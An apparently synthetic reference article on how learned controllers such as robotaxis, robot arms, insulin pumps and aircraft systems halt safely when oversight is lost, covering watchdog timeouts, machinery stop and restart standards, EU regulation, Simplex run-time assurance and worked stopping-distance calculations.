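# Safe halting of learned controllers when oversight is lost, and re-certification before restart

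## What it means to stop safely and to start again

A learned controller is a control system whose mapping from inputs to actions was learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Neural networks can steer cars, move robot arms and adjust insulin doses in this way. People or independent monitors usually watch such a system and can intervene through an oversight link, which carries information about the controller to them and their commands back to it. Safe halting concerns what the system should do when that supervision fails. Re-certification means checking and approving a system again after it has halted or changed, which must happen before it restarts. Both problems are older than neural networks, and most of the vocabulary comes from factories, aircraft and road vehicles.

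### Why learned controllers need watching

A training algorithm adjusts a network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation. Nobody can read the result as a list of rules, so an engineer cannot point to the line of code that makes a car brake, as they could in a controller written by hand. The network also returns an output for every input, so it produces a steering angle even for a scene unlike anything in its training, often with no dependable warning that the angle is unreliable.

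Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and testing alone soon becomes impractical for rare failures. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the standard in commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. Supporting a rate that low by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take roughly three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years of round-the-clock flying by 1,000 aircraft. The alternative is mathematical proof. Researchers have proved some neural controllers safe, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who review the field in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, found that engineers typically handle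 physical hazards with formal guarantees but still rely heavily on trials for inputs outside the training distribution.

California highway police sometimes run a rolling road block, in which a patrol car zigzags slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo robotaxi that tried to drive past one. Hogan does not trace the error to a trained component, so the case illustrates the difficulty of handling unfamiliar situations in automated driving generally.

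### Four ways to lose oversight

The simplest way to lose oversight is for the communication link to drop, as when a vehicle enters a tunnel or a cell mast loses power. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

An overseer can be present but unable to respond in time, as happened the same weekend. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. Requests for confirmation came in bunches and created a backlog, and some late replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune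 (2025) that the event looked to him like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This kind of overload is hard to detect by checking the connection, which may work perfectly while requests go unanswered.

Sometimes the monitor breaks. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, recorded a small case on a prototype for a wheelchair that a person drives remotely over the internet. It has no learned controller, but the supervision problem is the same. On rough ground, vibration repeatedly broke a contact in the motion sensor's wiring. Only 41 of 100 expected readings arrived, with one gap of 2.06 seconds, while the cameras and laser scanner kept recording. Chandra and colleagues have since specified a monitor that would flag a sensor that stops sending readings, but have not built it.

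False data is harder to catch, because the monitor is running and messages arrive on time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls an F-16 fighter to wings level and pulls it up when a crash into terrain is imminent. If the navigation unit reported the aircraft's attitude wrongly, the same manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers guard against this with reasonableness checks, which reject values outside a credible range. But an altitude that is plausible and 300 metres wrong will pass such a check unless a second source contradicts it.

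### Heartbeats, watchdogs and the choice of timeout

A stop command can't get through a broken link, so the absence of messages has to trigger the stop. One end of the link sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows the link is working. A watchdog, which is a timer at the other end, triggers a fallback when heartbeats stop arriving.

In *HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for driverless racing cars, the monitor records when each heartbeat arrives. A timer repeatedly checks how long ago the last one came, and the monitor stops the car if that time exceeds a threshold. One variant numbers the heartbeats so that the monitor can tell which ones are missing.

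The wheelchair design adds a graded response. Its main computer sends ten heartbeats a second to a separate safety microcontroller. If half a second passes without a valid message, the microcontroller sets the motors to zero speed. After one more second without one, it applies the brake. Chandra and colleagues have specified this sequence but have not yet tested it.

Watchdogs can monitor in both directions, and they can monitor each other. On the research vehicle *ZeloS* (2025), a central watchdog stops all the drive modules if an expected message fails to arrive, and each drive module stops itself if central commands cease. An earlier driverless car, *Caroline* (2014), had a master watchdog over its computers and a separate gateway that triggered an emergency stop if the master watchdog failed. Any such chain has to end with a component that nothing else monitors. In the wheelchair, that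 component is the microcontroller, and Chandra and colleagues list a microcontroller crash as an open gap in the design.

A shorter watchdog timeout detects a real loss of oversight sooner but produces more nuisance stops, which are halts that occur when nothing dangerous is happening. These stops can also reduce safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where reopening needlessly does little harm but failing to detect a passenger could injure them.

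The trade-off can be steep. Suppose a link carries ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and loses each one independently with probability 0.01. The chance of losing three given heartbeats in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A watchdog that stops the vehicle after three consecutive losses will cause about 36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036 nuisance stops per vehicle-hour, or 36 an hour across a fleet of 1,000 vehicles. If the watchdog waits for five losses, the fleet figure falls to about 0.0036 an hour, or one stop every eleven or twelve days.

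That improvement adds 0.2 seconds of delay. A car at 108 km/h covers six metres in that time. The wheelchair is intended for speeds below 2 km/h and would move at most about eleven centimetres, so its designers' choice of five losses, from a permitted range of three to five, adds little distance.

All of this assumes that heartbeats are lost independently. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, because whatever blocked one message (a bridge, a crowded cell, a change of mast) is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the link still loses 1 per cent of heartbeats overall, but each loss has an even chance of being followed by another, bursts begin 180 times an hour and last two heartbeats on average. A quarter of them last at least three heartbeats, and a sixteenth last at least five.

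| Consecutive losses before a stop | Delay | Stops per vehicle-hour, independent losses | Stops per hour in a fleet of 1,000, independent losses | Stops per vehicle-hour, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.036 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.00036 | 0.36 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.0000036 | 0.0036 | 11.25 |

Waiting for five consecutive losses instead of three cuts nuisance stops by a factor of 10,000 if losses are independent, but only by a factor of four with these bursts, which make the vehicle unusable at either setting. The burst figures are invented, but they show why a designer can justify a timeout only with a record of how long real gaps last. The average loss rate gives very little information about that.

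Losses that affect every vehicle at once invalidate the calculation in a different way. One network failure a year that silenced the whole fleet for several seconds would add 1,000 stops, or about 0.11 an hour on average, some thirty times the figure for independent losses at the five-loss setting. The average also obscures the more serious problem, which is that all 1,000 vehicles would stop within the same second. Waiting for a sixth or seventh heartbeat would not help. Remote assistance that treats each vehicle as a separate problem may also struggle to clear them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so particular cars might have to move first.

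Another limit of any timer is that it suits a link that is either up or down, while Zheng and colleagues note that real faults are typically gradual or ambiguous. A deteriorating signal can make a system react late or switch back and forth between normal operation and fallback.

### Where a system can safely wait

The watchdog triggers the exit from normal operation, but the state the machine should enter next depends on the machine. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which does not require a standstill.

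Standstill is usually right for a robot arm, but an arm holding up a heavy part may drop it if the power goes off. This is one reason machinery standards distinguish several categories of stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and Hobbs and colleagues give a loiter circle as its safe state. For a spacecraft, they give a stable orbit. A car on a motorway can stop, but in a live lane it obstructs the fast traffic behind it. The hard shoulder is better, but the car must keep sensing and steering for some time after the fault to reach it. The industry calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, and standards bodies have disagreed about whether it always counts as safe.

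An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes presents the opposite problem to the robot arm. The patient's body makes little or no insulin, so if the pump stops, blood sugar will climb to a dangerous level within hours. If the pump keeps delivering too high a dose, blood sugar can fall dangerously low. The sensible fallback is a modest fixed rate that the patient and clinician set in advance. Like the aircraft's loiter circle, which lasts only as long as the fuel, this fallback gives someone time to act but does not remove the need to.

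The system must also be able to reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. Engineers would say the car is outside the recoverable set. Every tenth of a second that the watchdog waits reduces the margin between normal operation and such a position.

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its normal function and moving to a defined safe condition. A fail-operational system continues its function at full performance despite the fault. Stolte and colleagues place fail-degraded systems between these two. A fail-degraded system continues safely at reduced performance, as when an engine in "limp home" mode lets the driver finish the trip slowly. They proposed strict definitions because they found that published work used the terms inconsistently, with some papers calling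 a system fail-operational if it kept running only long enough to stop.

Their steering example shows why the label applies to a particular fault in a particular part. Two electric motors turn the wheels of a car that has no mechanical steering column. One motor develops a fault and switches itself to zero torque, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only enough to steer safely at reduced performance, the steering is fail-degraded. If the car had only one motor, the same fail-safe shutdown would leave it unable to steer. A learned controller can likewise shut down cleanly and still leave its vehicle in danger, unless some other component can take the vehicle to a safe state.

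### Three questions before a restart

After a successful halt, operators need to know whether the link has returned, whether the physical situation is safe, and whether the controller itself is still fit to run. People easily treat these as one question because the answer to all three is often yes after a brief dropout.

Software can largely determine whether the link has returned, provided it requires more than one fresh heartbeat. The wheelchair design checks sequence numbers to discard duplicate or out-of-order commands. After a timeout, it keeps the chair still until the two ends have set up a new session and the remote driver has released and re-pressed a dead-man control, a switch that permits motion only while held. Without that last step, the chair could start moving as soon as the link returned if the driver had kept pressing the control since the link failed.

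The surroundings may have changed during the halt, and a good connection does not show whether they have. A technician may have reached into the robot's cell, traffic may have closed in around the car, or the patient may have eaten or taken insulin by hand. Someone on site, or sensors that the operator has reason to trust, must establish that movement or dosing can safely resume from the present state.

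Judging whether the controller is still fit to run requires evidence. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system to its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements meet the user's needs, and certification, which determines whether the system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. A ten-second power loss at a mast changes none of these findings, because the controller's weights are the same and the earlier tests are as good or as poor as before. Repeating the tests after every dropout would be expensive and reveal nothing new.

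A controller needs re-certification, however, if it did something wrong before the halt, if engineers have changed its software since, or if it will now work in conditions that the original tests did not cover. In each case, the old approval no longer describes the system that is about to start. Even if the robotaxi at the rolling road block had had a perfect connection and a clear road ahead, there would have been reason to doubt how its software would handle the next road block. Waymo's recall took the form of a software update, which somebody also has to check.

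Halts with no known cause are the hard cases. A controller that goes silent may have lost its radio, or its computer may have frozen because of a defect that will freeze it again. Until someone finds the cause, a returning heartbeat shows only that the link is working.

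## Industrial robots and mobile machines: stop, reset and restart

Factories have older and more detailed rules for restarting stopped machines than any other setting. An industrial robot moving at full speed can kill, and it is most likely to hit someone who entered its enclosure to clear a jam or adjust a tool and is still inside when it restarts. An open gate or a pressed button triggers most factory stops, and a lost link triggers only some, but the steps for restarting are largely the same.

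### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The sixth edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. It suits a robot arm whose drive electronics have failed, because they may not be able to slow the arm down. Springs clamp the joint brakes shut as soon as the current holding them open stops. The arm may leave its programmed path while it stops, and repeated category 0 stops wear the brakes.

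A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then cuts it once the machine is still. For example, if someone reaches through a light curtain (a row of beams that detects people) while an arm is swinging a heavy casting, the motors brake the arm along its path. Once the arm stops, the power goes off and the mechanical brakes hold it in place.

In a category 2 stop, the machine also slows under control, but the power stays on afterwards. An arm holding a windscreen can therefore keep its exact position while it waits for the next car body. A powered arm could move again if its controller failed, so something must monitor the standstill.

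Emergency stops must belong to category 0 or 1. Categories 1 and 2 both need some working part of the control system to slow the arm. If a neural network controls the arm and also computes the braking movement, a stop ordered because the network has failed would depend on that same network. Conventional drive software can do the braking instead.

### From stop to restart

Suppose a technician opens the gate of a robot's enclosure to free a jammed part. A switch on the gate triggers a category 1 stop, and the control system latches it, so the stop stays in force even if the switch closes again. Without latching, the arm could move as soon as the gate swung shut behind the technician.

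The technician frees the part, leaves and closes the gate. This clears the cause of the stop, but the stop stays latched until somebody presses a reset button. The button sits outside the fence, out of reach from inside, with a clear view of the enclosure. The control system accepts the reset only if the gate switch and the other protective devices are working. Engineers often make the system respond to a change in the button's signal, so a jammed or taped-down button has no effect. The reset releases the latch but does not move the arm, which starts only after a separate start command.

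The operator presses reset to confirm that nobody is inside the enclosure and that the safeguards are back in place. A separate start command, which someone else may give, resumes production. If one button did both jobs, a person who only wanted to clear an alarm would set the arm moving. Some large enclosures with blind spots have an additional reset button inside, which the last person must press on the way out.

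### The standards and a lost radio link

Several international standards cover parts of this sequence. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. ISO 14118 covers ways to prevent unexpected start-up, including a start caused by a control fault or by power coming back. ISO 13849-1 contains the requirements for manual reset and defines performance levels for the reliability of safety circuits, such as the one that connects the gate switch to the motor power. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A thousand robots running 6,000 hours a year each would have between about 0.6 and 6 such failures a year in that circuit. This rate applies to the switch, wiring and logic, and does not depend on how well the robot's own program performs.

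Robots also have their own standard. The third edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* replaced the 2011 text in February 2025. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because many hazards depend on the tool the robot carries and where it works. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application and its enclosure. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision spells out requirements for safety functions that earlier editions only implied. Part 1 has a clause on restart interlocks and reset, an annex on how to implement them, and a description of a "normal stop". IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, explains that this stop should not release the load unintentionally and should give people less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

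Only some of these standards deal directly with a lost radio link.

| Standard and edition | Main subject | Bearing on a failed wireless control link |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60204-1 (2016, amended 2021) | Electrical equipment and stop categories | The machine stops automatically after a period set by the risk assessment. Renewed contact must not restart it. |
| ISO 13850 (2015) | Emergency stop | A button on a wireless handset may be out of contact, so the machine also needs a permanently available one. |
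| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Reliability of safety circuits, manual reset | It sets no radio-specific response. If a signal-loss stop protects people, that stop must reach the required performance level. |
| ISO 14118 (2017) | Unexpected start-up | A fault or a returning supply must not set the machine moving. |
| ISO 10218-1 (2025) | Design of industrial robots | It includes communications among the safety functions. The 2011 edition required a protective stop when a wireless handset lost contact in manual mode, and a deliberate action before motion resumed. |

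IEC 60204-1 comes closest to a complete rule for lost oversight because it covers both stopping when the signal is lost and what happens when the signal returns. It leaves the timeout to the manufacturer, who must balance delayed stops against nuisance stops, as with any watchdog.

### Starting and stopping under the EU Machinery Regulation

These standards are voluntary, but they carry legal weight in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the mandatory requirements for machinery, and a machine that conforms to the relevant standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet them. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions). Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. Road vehicles and aircraft mostly fall outside both laws and have their own rules.

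Under the safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation, a machine may start, or restart after any stoppage, only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or to stop the machine from starting.

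European law normally requires a separate start command, but machines in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. A warehouse robot that has stopped for a pedestrian can therefore move on when the path is clear. It may also resume by itself after losing contact with its supervisor, but only if the manufacturer's risk assessment justifies this. The same would apply to a fallback controller that automatically hands control back to a learned one.

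The stop control must take priority over the start control. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators, the parts that produce movement. If it needs to keep the power on, as in a category 2 stop, it must monitor and maintain the standstill. An emergency stop stays in force until somebody releases the device, and releasing it permits a restart but does not start the machine.

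Control systems must also be designed so that hardware faults, logic faults and foreseeable human errors do not create hazards. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, which stays available for five years after each upload.

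Under the European Union's 2006 directive, a machine with cableless control must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. The newer Regulation instead requires that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This allows for machines that are safer if they finish a movement or lower a load before stopping. Manufacturers also have more to prove, because stopping no longer automatically satisfies the requirement.

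A separate provision covers the loss, return or fluctuation of the power supply or network connection. None of these may cause an unexpected start, block a stop command already given, or make the machine drop what it is holding. The protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. The 2006 directive applied this provision only to the power supply. The European edition of the robot standard (ISO, 2025) has a table matching its clauses to the legal requirements, which still uses the old heading, "Failure of the power supply". Those clauses cover power loss, safety functions and the ability to hold a position, so they may well help with network failures too. But a manufacturer cannot assume from the table that following them satisfies the newer requirement.

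### Supervising machines that travel

Annex III has extra requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless loader in a quarry. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function through which a person can remotely receive information and alerts and give limited orders: stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The function may permit these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.

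That condition prevents a supervisor from restarting a loader while looking at a frozen video image. Read literally, it would also prevent a remote stop in the same situation, which is almost certainly not the purpose. The same section reduces this problem by providing that the machinery "shall not be able to operate" if the supervisory function is not active, so a loader that loses supervision should stop without waiting for an order.

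However, the Regulation does not define "active" or set a time limit for detecting the loss. Its definition of the supervisory function refers to surveillance that is not permanent, so nobody has to watch the machine continuously. The connection could be working and the console open while the only supervisor was busy with another machine, much as Waymo's remote workers fell behind in San Francisco. To guard against this, a quarry operator would need a limit on unanswered alerts, which the requirement does not mention.

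The provision for remote-controlled machinery is more specific. The machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if it detects no validation signal (in effect a heartbeat) within a specified time.

An autonomous machine's on-board control system must also carry out the safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, have sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both. A supervisor who orders a start without noticing a worker behind the loader should therefore not be able to override the obstacle detection.

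### Retraining and renewed approval

The Regulation covers learned controllers that may change after the machine goes on sale. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as recognising people and stopping the machine, an independent assessment body must be involved before the machine goes on sale. Such machines must keep to their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, with each record kept for a year.

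The EU Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that continues to learn in the factory plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a network whose weights the manufacturer fixed before sale, which describes most learned controllers in this reference. Annex III's general principles require a risk assessment of the system's "intended evolution", which suggests that the drafters had changing behaviour in mind. A narrow reading would exclude a network with fixed weights from the special procedure even if people's safety depended on it.

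The other provision covers changes by physical or digital means, including software updates. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes planned in advance. Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. Non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

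Suppose a factory owner retrains an arm to work faster, which the manufacturer made no provision for, and the arm now takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the light curtain should stand 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 metres further away. If there is no room, and the owner has to add another sensor and alter the safety control system to use it, the retraining is a substantial modification. If the owner instead retrains the arm to handle a new product and it starts dropping parts inside a fence that still contains them, the retraining is probably not a substantial modification, because the existing protection is still enough, even though the controller may have changed more.

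The law on learned safety systems is unfinished. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They remove AI-enabled machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and oblige the European Commission to write the relevant ones into machinery law, through secondary legislation that applies from 2 August 2028. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, says these include the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. Duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents will also move to machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in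 the meantime.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises this as a two-year gap. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show the driver why. The gap is not specific to machinery, however, because Mondaq gives the same August 2028 date for high-risk AI in other regulated products. The claim that machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific duties is also too broad, since the Regulation requires records from self-evolving systems. But those records serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The forklift driver would have no right to them under that provision, and the Regulation has no detailed requirements for training data.

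### The safety circuit and the trained policy

No step between stop and restart checks the learned controller's policy, the trained mapping from sensor readings to movements. For example, a change in the factory lighting might make a robot arm swing too wide and break a light curtain's beam. The arm stops, an operator checks that nobody is inside the guarded area, the reset confirms that the curtain works, and the start command runs the same policy under the same lights. The arm is likely to swing wide again, even though every step was carried out correctly.

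Machinery engineers write their safety rules on the assumption that any program may fail, so they require protection from separate parts that do not depend on it. A fence and a gate switch protect the technician equally well from a faulty hand-written program and a badly trained network. As long as the fence can contain everything the arm might do or throw, a poor policy can only waste production time and break parts, so checking the safeguards before restart is the right test for people's safety.

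This answer is weaker when people and machines share a space, and it fails when the protective device is itself learned. No fence separates a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle from the staff. If the robot relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, a self-test can confirm that the camera and computer are running, but not that the network will recognise a person in an unfamiliar raincoat. The independent assessment required by the Regulation takes place before the machine goes on sale. Restarting after a near miss requires the ordinary start conditions but no new test of the network. An operator could reasonably add one, for instance by replaying the recorded scene through the network before anyone presses reset.

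### A robot that waits for its verifier

Recent research on learned robots includes a counterpart to the signal-loss stop. In *AGM*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) worked with a six-joint arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, or put a given number of cubes into a bin, and then press a button. A cube on a table looks much the same before the second repetition as before the fourth, so the policy loses count. AGM keeps track of progress by breaking the task into a list of steps and moving to the next step only after separate software has verified that the current one is complete.

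The verification matters because a robot can attempt a step and fail. In simulations of the repeated pick-and-place task, the robot succeeded in every trial with verification and in 32 per cent of trials when the system counted attempts instead. In the bin task, where a released cube nearly always lands in the right place, it succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with verification and 82 per cent when the system counted attempts.

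On the physical robot, the verification software ran on a different computer from the arm's controller, so the connection between them could fail. If a query fails, the software returns a "no answer" marker, and AGM stays on the current step and retries after a pause, without assuming a verdict. Gao and colleagues also tested the services before each trial and voided any trial in which a fault occurred. The success rates of 100 and 82 per cent on the two physical tasks, from 50 trials each, therefore do not show how well the robot performs when the connection fails.

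Unlike a latched stop in a factory, this hold pauses progress through the task without cutting motor power, and it ends once a query succeeds, without a person having to reset it. A separate safety layer limits how far each joint can move at a time, and a 2.7-second timeout releases a grasp that would otherwise remain undecided. This arrangement is proportionate for small plastic cubes on a table.

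AGM is less cautious about repeated negative verdicts than about missing ones. It moves on after two consecutive rejections at the target, or three at the bin, so that a verifier that keeps rejecting good placements can't block the robot forever. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can turn a blocked task into a wrong count. The same rule would be unacceptable for a gate switch. The verifier can also be wrong when the connection is perfect. In a held-out test on simulated events, it missed all four failed placements in a container, although four cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

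Two of the preparations come closer to checking the learned system than anything in the machinery rules. Before each run, the software compares every instruction it could send to the policy with the wording used in training, and it will not start if any differ. This catches unfamiliar wording but would not detect a camera knocked out of position. Gao and colleagues also replayed all 194 recorded demonstrations through the step-tracking software before letting it control the arm. The software reached the last step in every demonstration but failed to issue the final stop signal in two. Because the replay used recorded movements, it tested the software that supervises the policy but not the policy itself.

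## Neural controllers backed by a verified fallback

Engineers can fence off a factory robot but not a car or an aircraft, so they must limit what the vehicle's learned controller can do while it is running. Run-time assurance does this by monitoring the system and overriding the controller when a safety condition is about to fail.

The method also works when the main controller is a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from the instructor had no effect because only the student could act on them. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

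### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a widely used form of run-time assurance. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. Its primary controller performs well but, like most neural networks, has not been fully verified. A fallback controller that is simple enough to verify runs beside it. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and sends one controller's commands to the motors and brakes.

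The fallback does not need to match the neural network's abilities, because it only has to keep the vehicle safe. On a driverless car, for example, the network might overtake and merge, while the fallback can only brake in its lane. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large pre-trained models, with fallbacks such as emergency braking, a safe hover and driving at restricted speed.

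The decision module switches to the fallback when the vehicle approaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it. This check runs on board, so it still works when the oversight link fails. Engineers can also connect a watchdog to the decision module so missing heartbeats trigger the same switch. A later version called Neural Simplex addresses the separate problem of switching back.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the safety of this arrangement does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. This matters for re-certification because a retrained network would otherwise need a new safety case. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they present run-time assurance as an addition to it.

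They also describe two schools of thought about the fallback. One requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic before the system operates. The other allows an unverified fallback, but the system simulates the fallback's manoeuvre during operation. It keeps the most recent manoeuvre that was safe in simulation and can revert to it at any time.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

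Whether the switch comes in time depends on three sets of states, which Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines for a learned controller in a mobile phone network. The same definitions apply to a car approaching a wall:

- The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. Here, that means every state in which the car has not hit the wall.
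- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback, with the brakes it actually has, can keep the car in the safe set from then on.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the decision module leaves the learned controller in charge.

Terms vary between authors. Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".

The recoverable set must lie inside the safe set, because a car that has hit the wall has already broken the rule. It is usually smaller, because it leaves out states from which the car can no longer brake in time. The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, because the decision module acts only once the car has left the trigger set, and the fallback must still be able to save the car at that point. A monitor that switches only at the edge of the safe set will switch too late, and Al-Eryani considers it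 a common error to confuse the safe set with the recoverable set.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the error in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* with a system of three states, which can be pictured as a road, an icy slope and a ravine. On the road, the fallback keeps the vehicle where it is, while the learned controller drives onto the slope. Once on the slope, the vehicle slides into the ravine under either controller. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe will allow the move onto the slope. Checking a larger fixed number of steps ahead does not solve the problem, because the slope can always be longer than that.

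They call a set of states recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and if one step of the fallback, from any state in the set, leads to another state in the set. The decision module accepts the learned controller's command only if the next state would be in the recoverable set. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which stays in the set by definition. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it and never becomes unsafe.

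This rule can be too cautious, because a weak fallback restricts even a very good learned controller. In a variant of the example, the learned controller can drive back from the slope to the road, but the fallback cannot. The learned controller could go back and forth safely forever, yet the decision module never lets it leave the road, because the slope is not recoverable.

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this caution by training the decision module itself, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, their method often increased use of the learned controller by more than 50 per cent. It broke no safety rule in the scenarios they compared, whereas methods that looked ahead sometimes did. But their safety proof applies to a switching policy that earns the highest possible reward, which training does not guarantee. They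 chose their networks from those that had stayed safe in evaluation. The decision module, which is supposed to make up for the limits of testing, is therefore itself supported mainly by tests.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance for simple systems, but for complex ones the calculation may be impractical or produce a set much smaller than the true one. The system can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from its current state and check that it would stay safe throughout and end in a state where it can safely remain. Auto GCAS does this by comparing its projected recovery path with a profile of the terrain. The prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

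Auto GCAS also shows how to place the edge of the trigger set. Its designers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before then, so they did not count an automatic recovery after that point as a nuisance. The system therefore has to wait until the last 1.5 seconds but still act early enough to allow for its own delays.

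### Stopping distance when the switch is late

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards an obstacle when its oversight link fails. The watchdog waits for five missed heartbeats, at ten per second, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to engage, so the switch takes effect after 0.6 seconds. The learned controller may not behave sensibly in the meantime, so the calculation assumes that the controller issues its worst available command, which is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The fallback then brakes at 4 m/s².

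During the delay, the vehicle travels

10 × 0.6 + ½ × 2 × 0.6² = 6.36 m

and reaches a speed of 10 + 2 × 0.6 = 11.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

11.2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 15.68 m.

The vehicle needs about 22 m in total. With no delay it would need 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5 m.

For any speed v, delay t, acceleration a during the delay and braking rate b, the distance D is

D = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b.

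Expanding the last term and regrouping gives

D = v² ÷ 2b + (1 + a/b)(vt + ½at²).

The term v² ÷ 2b is the stopping distance with no delay, and vt + ½at² is the distance travelled during the delay. The factor 1 + a/b accounts for the extra speed the brakes must remove. In this example the factor is 1.5, so the 6.36 m travelled during the delay adds 9.54 m to the stopping distance.

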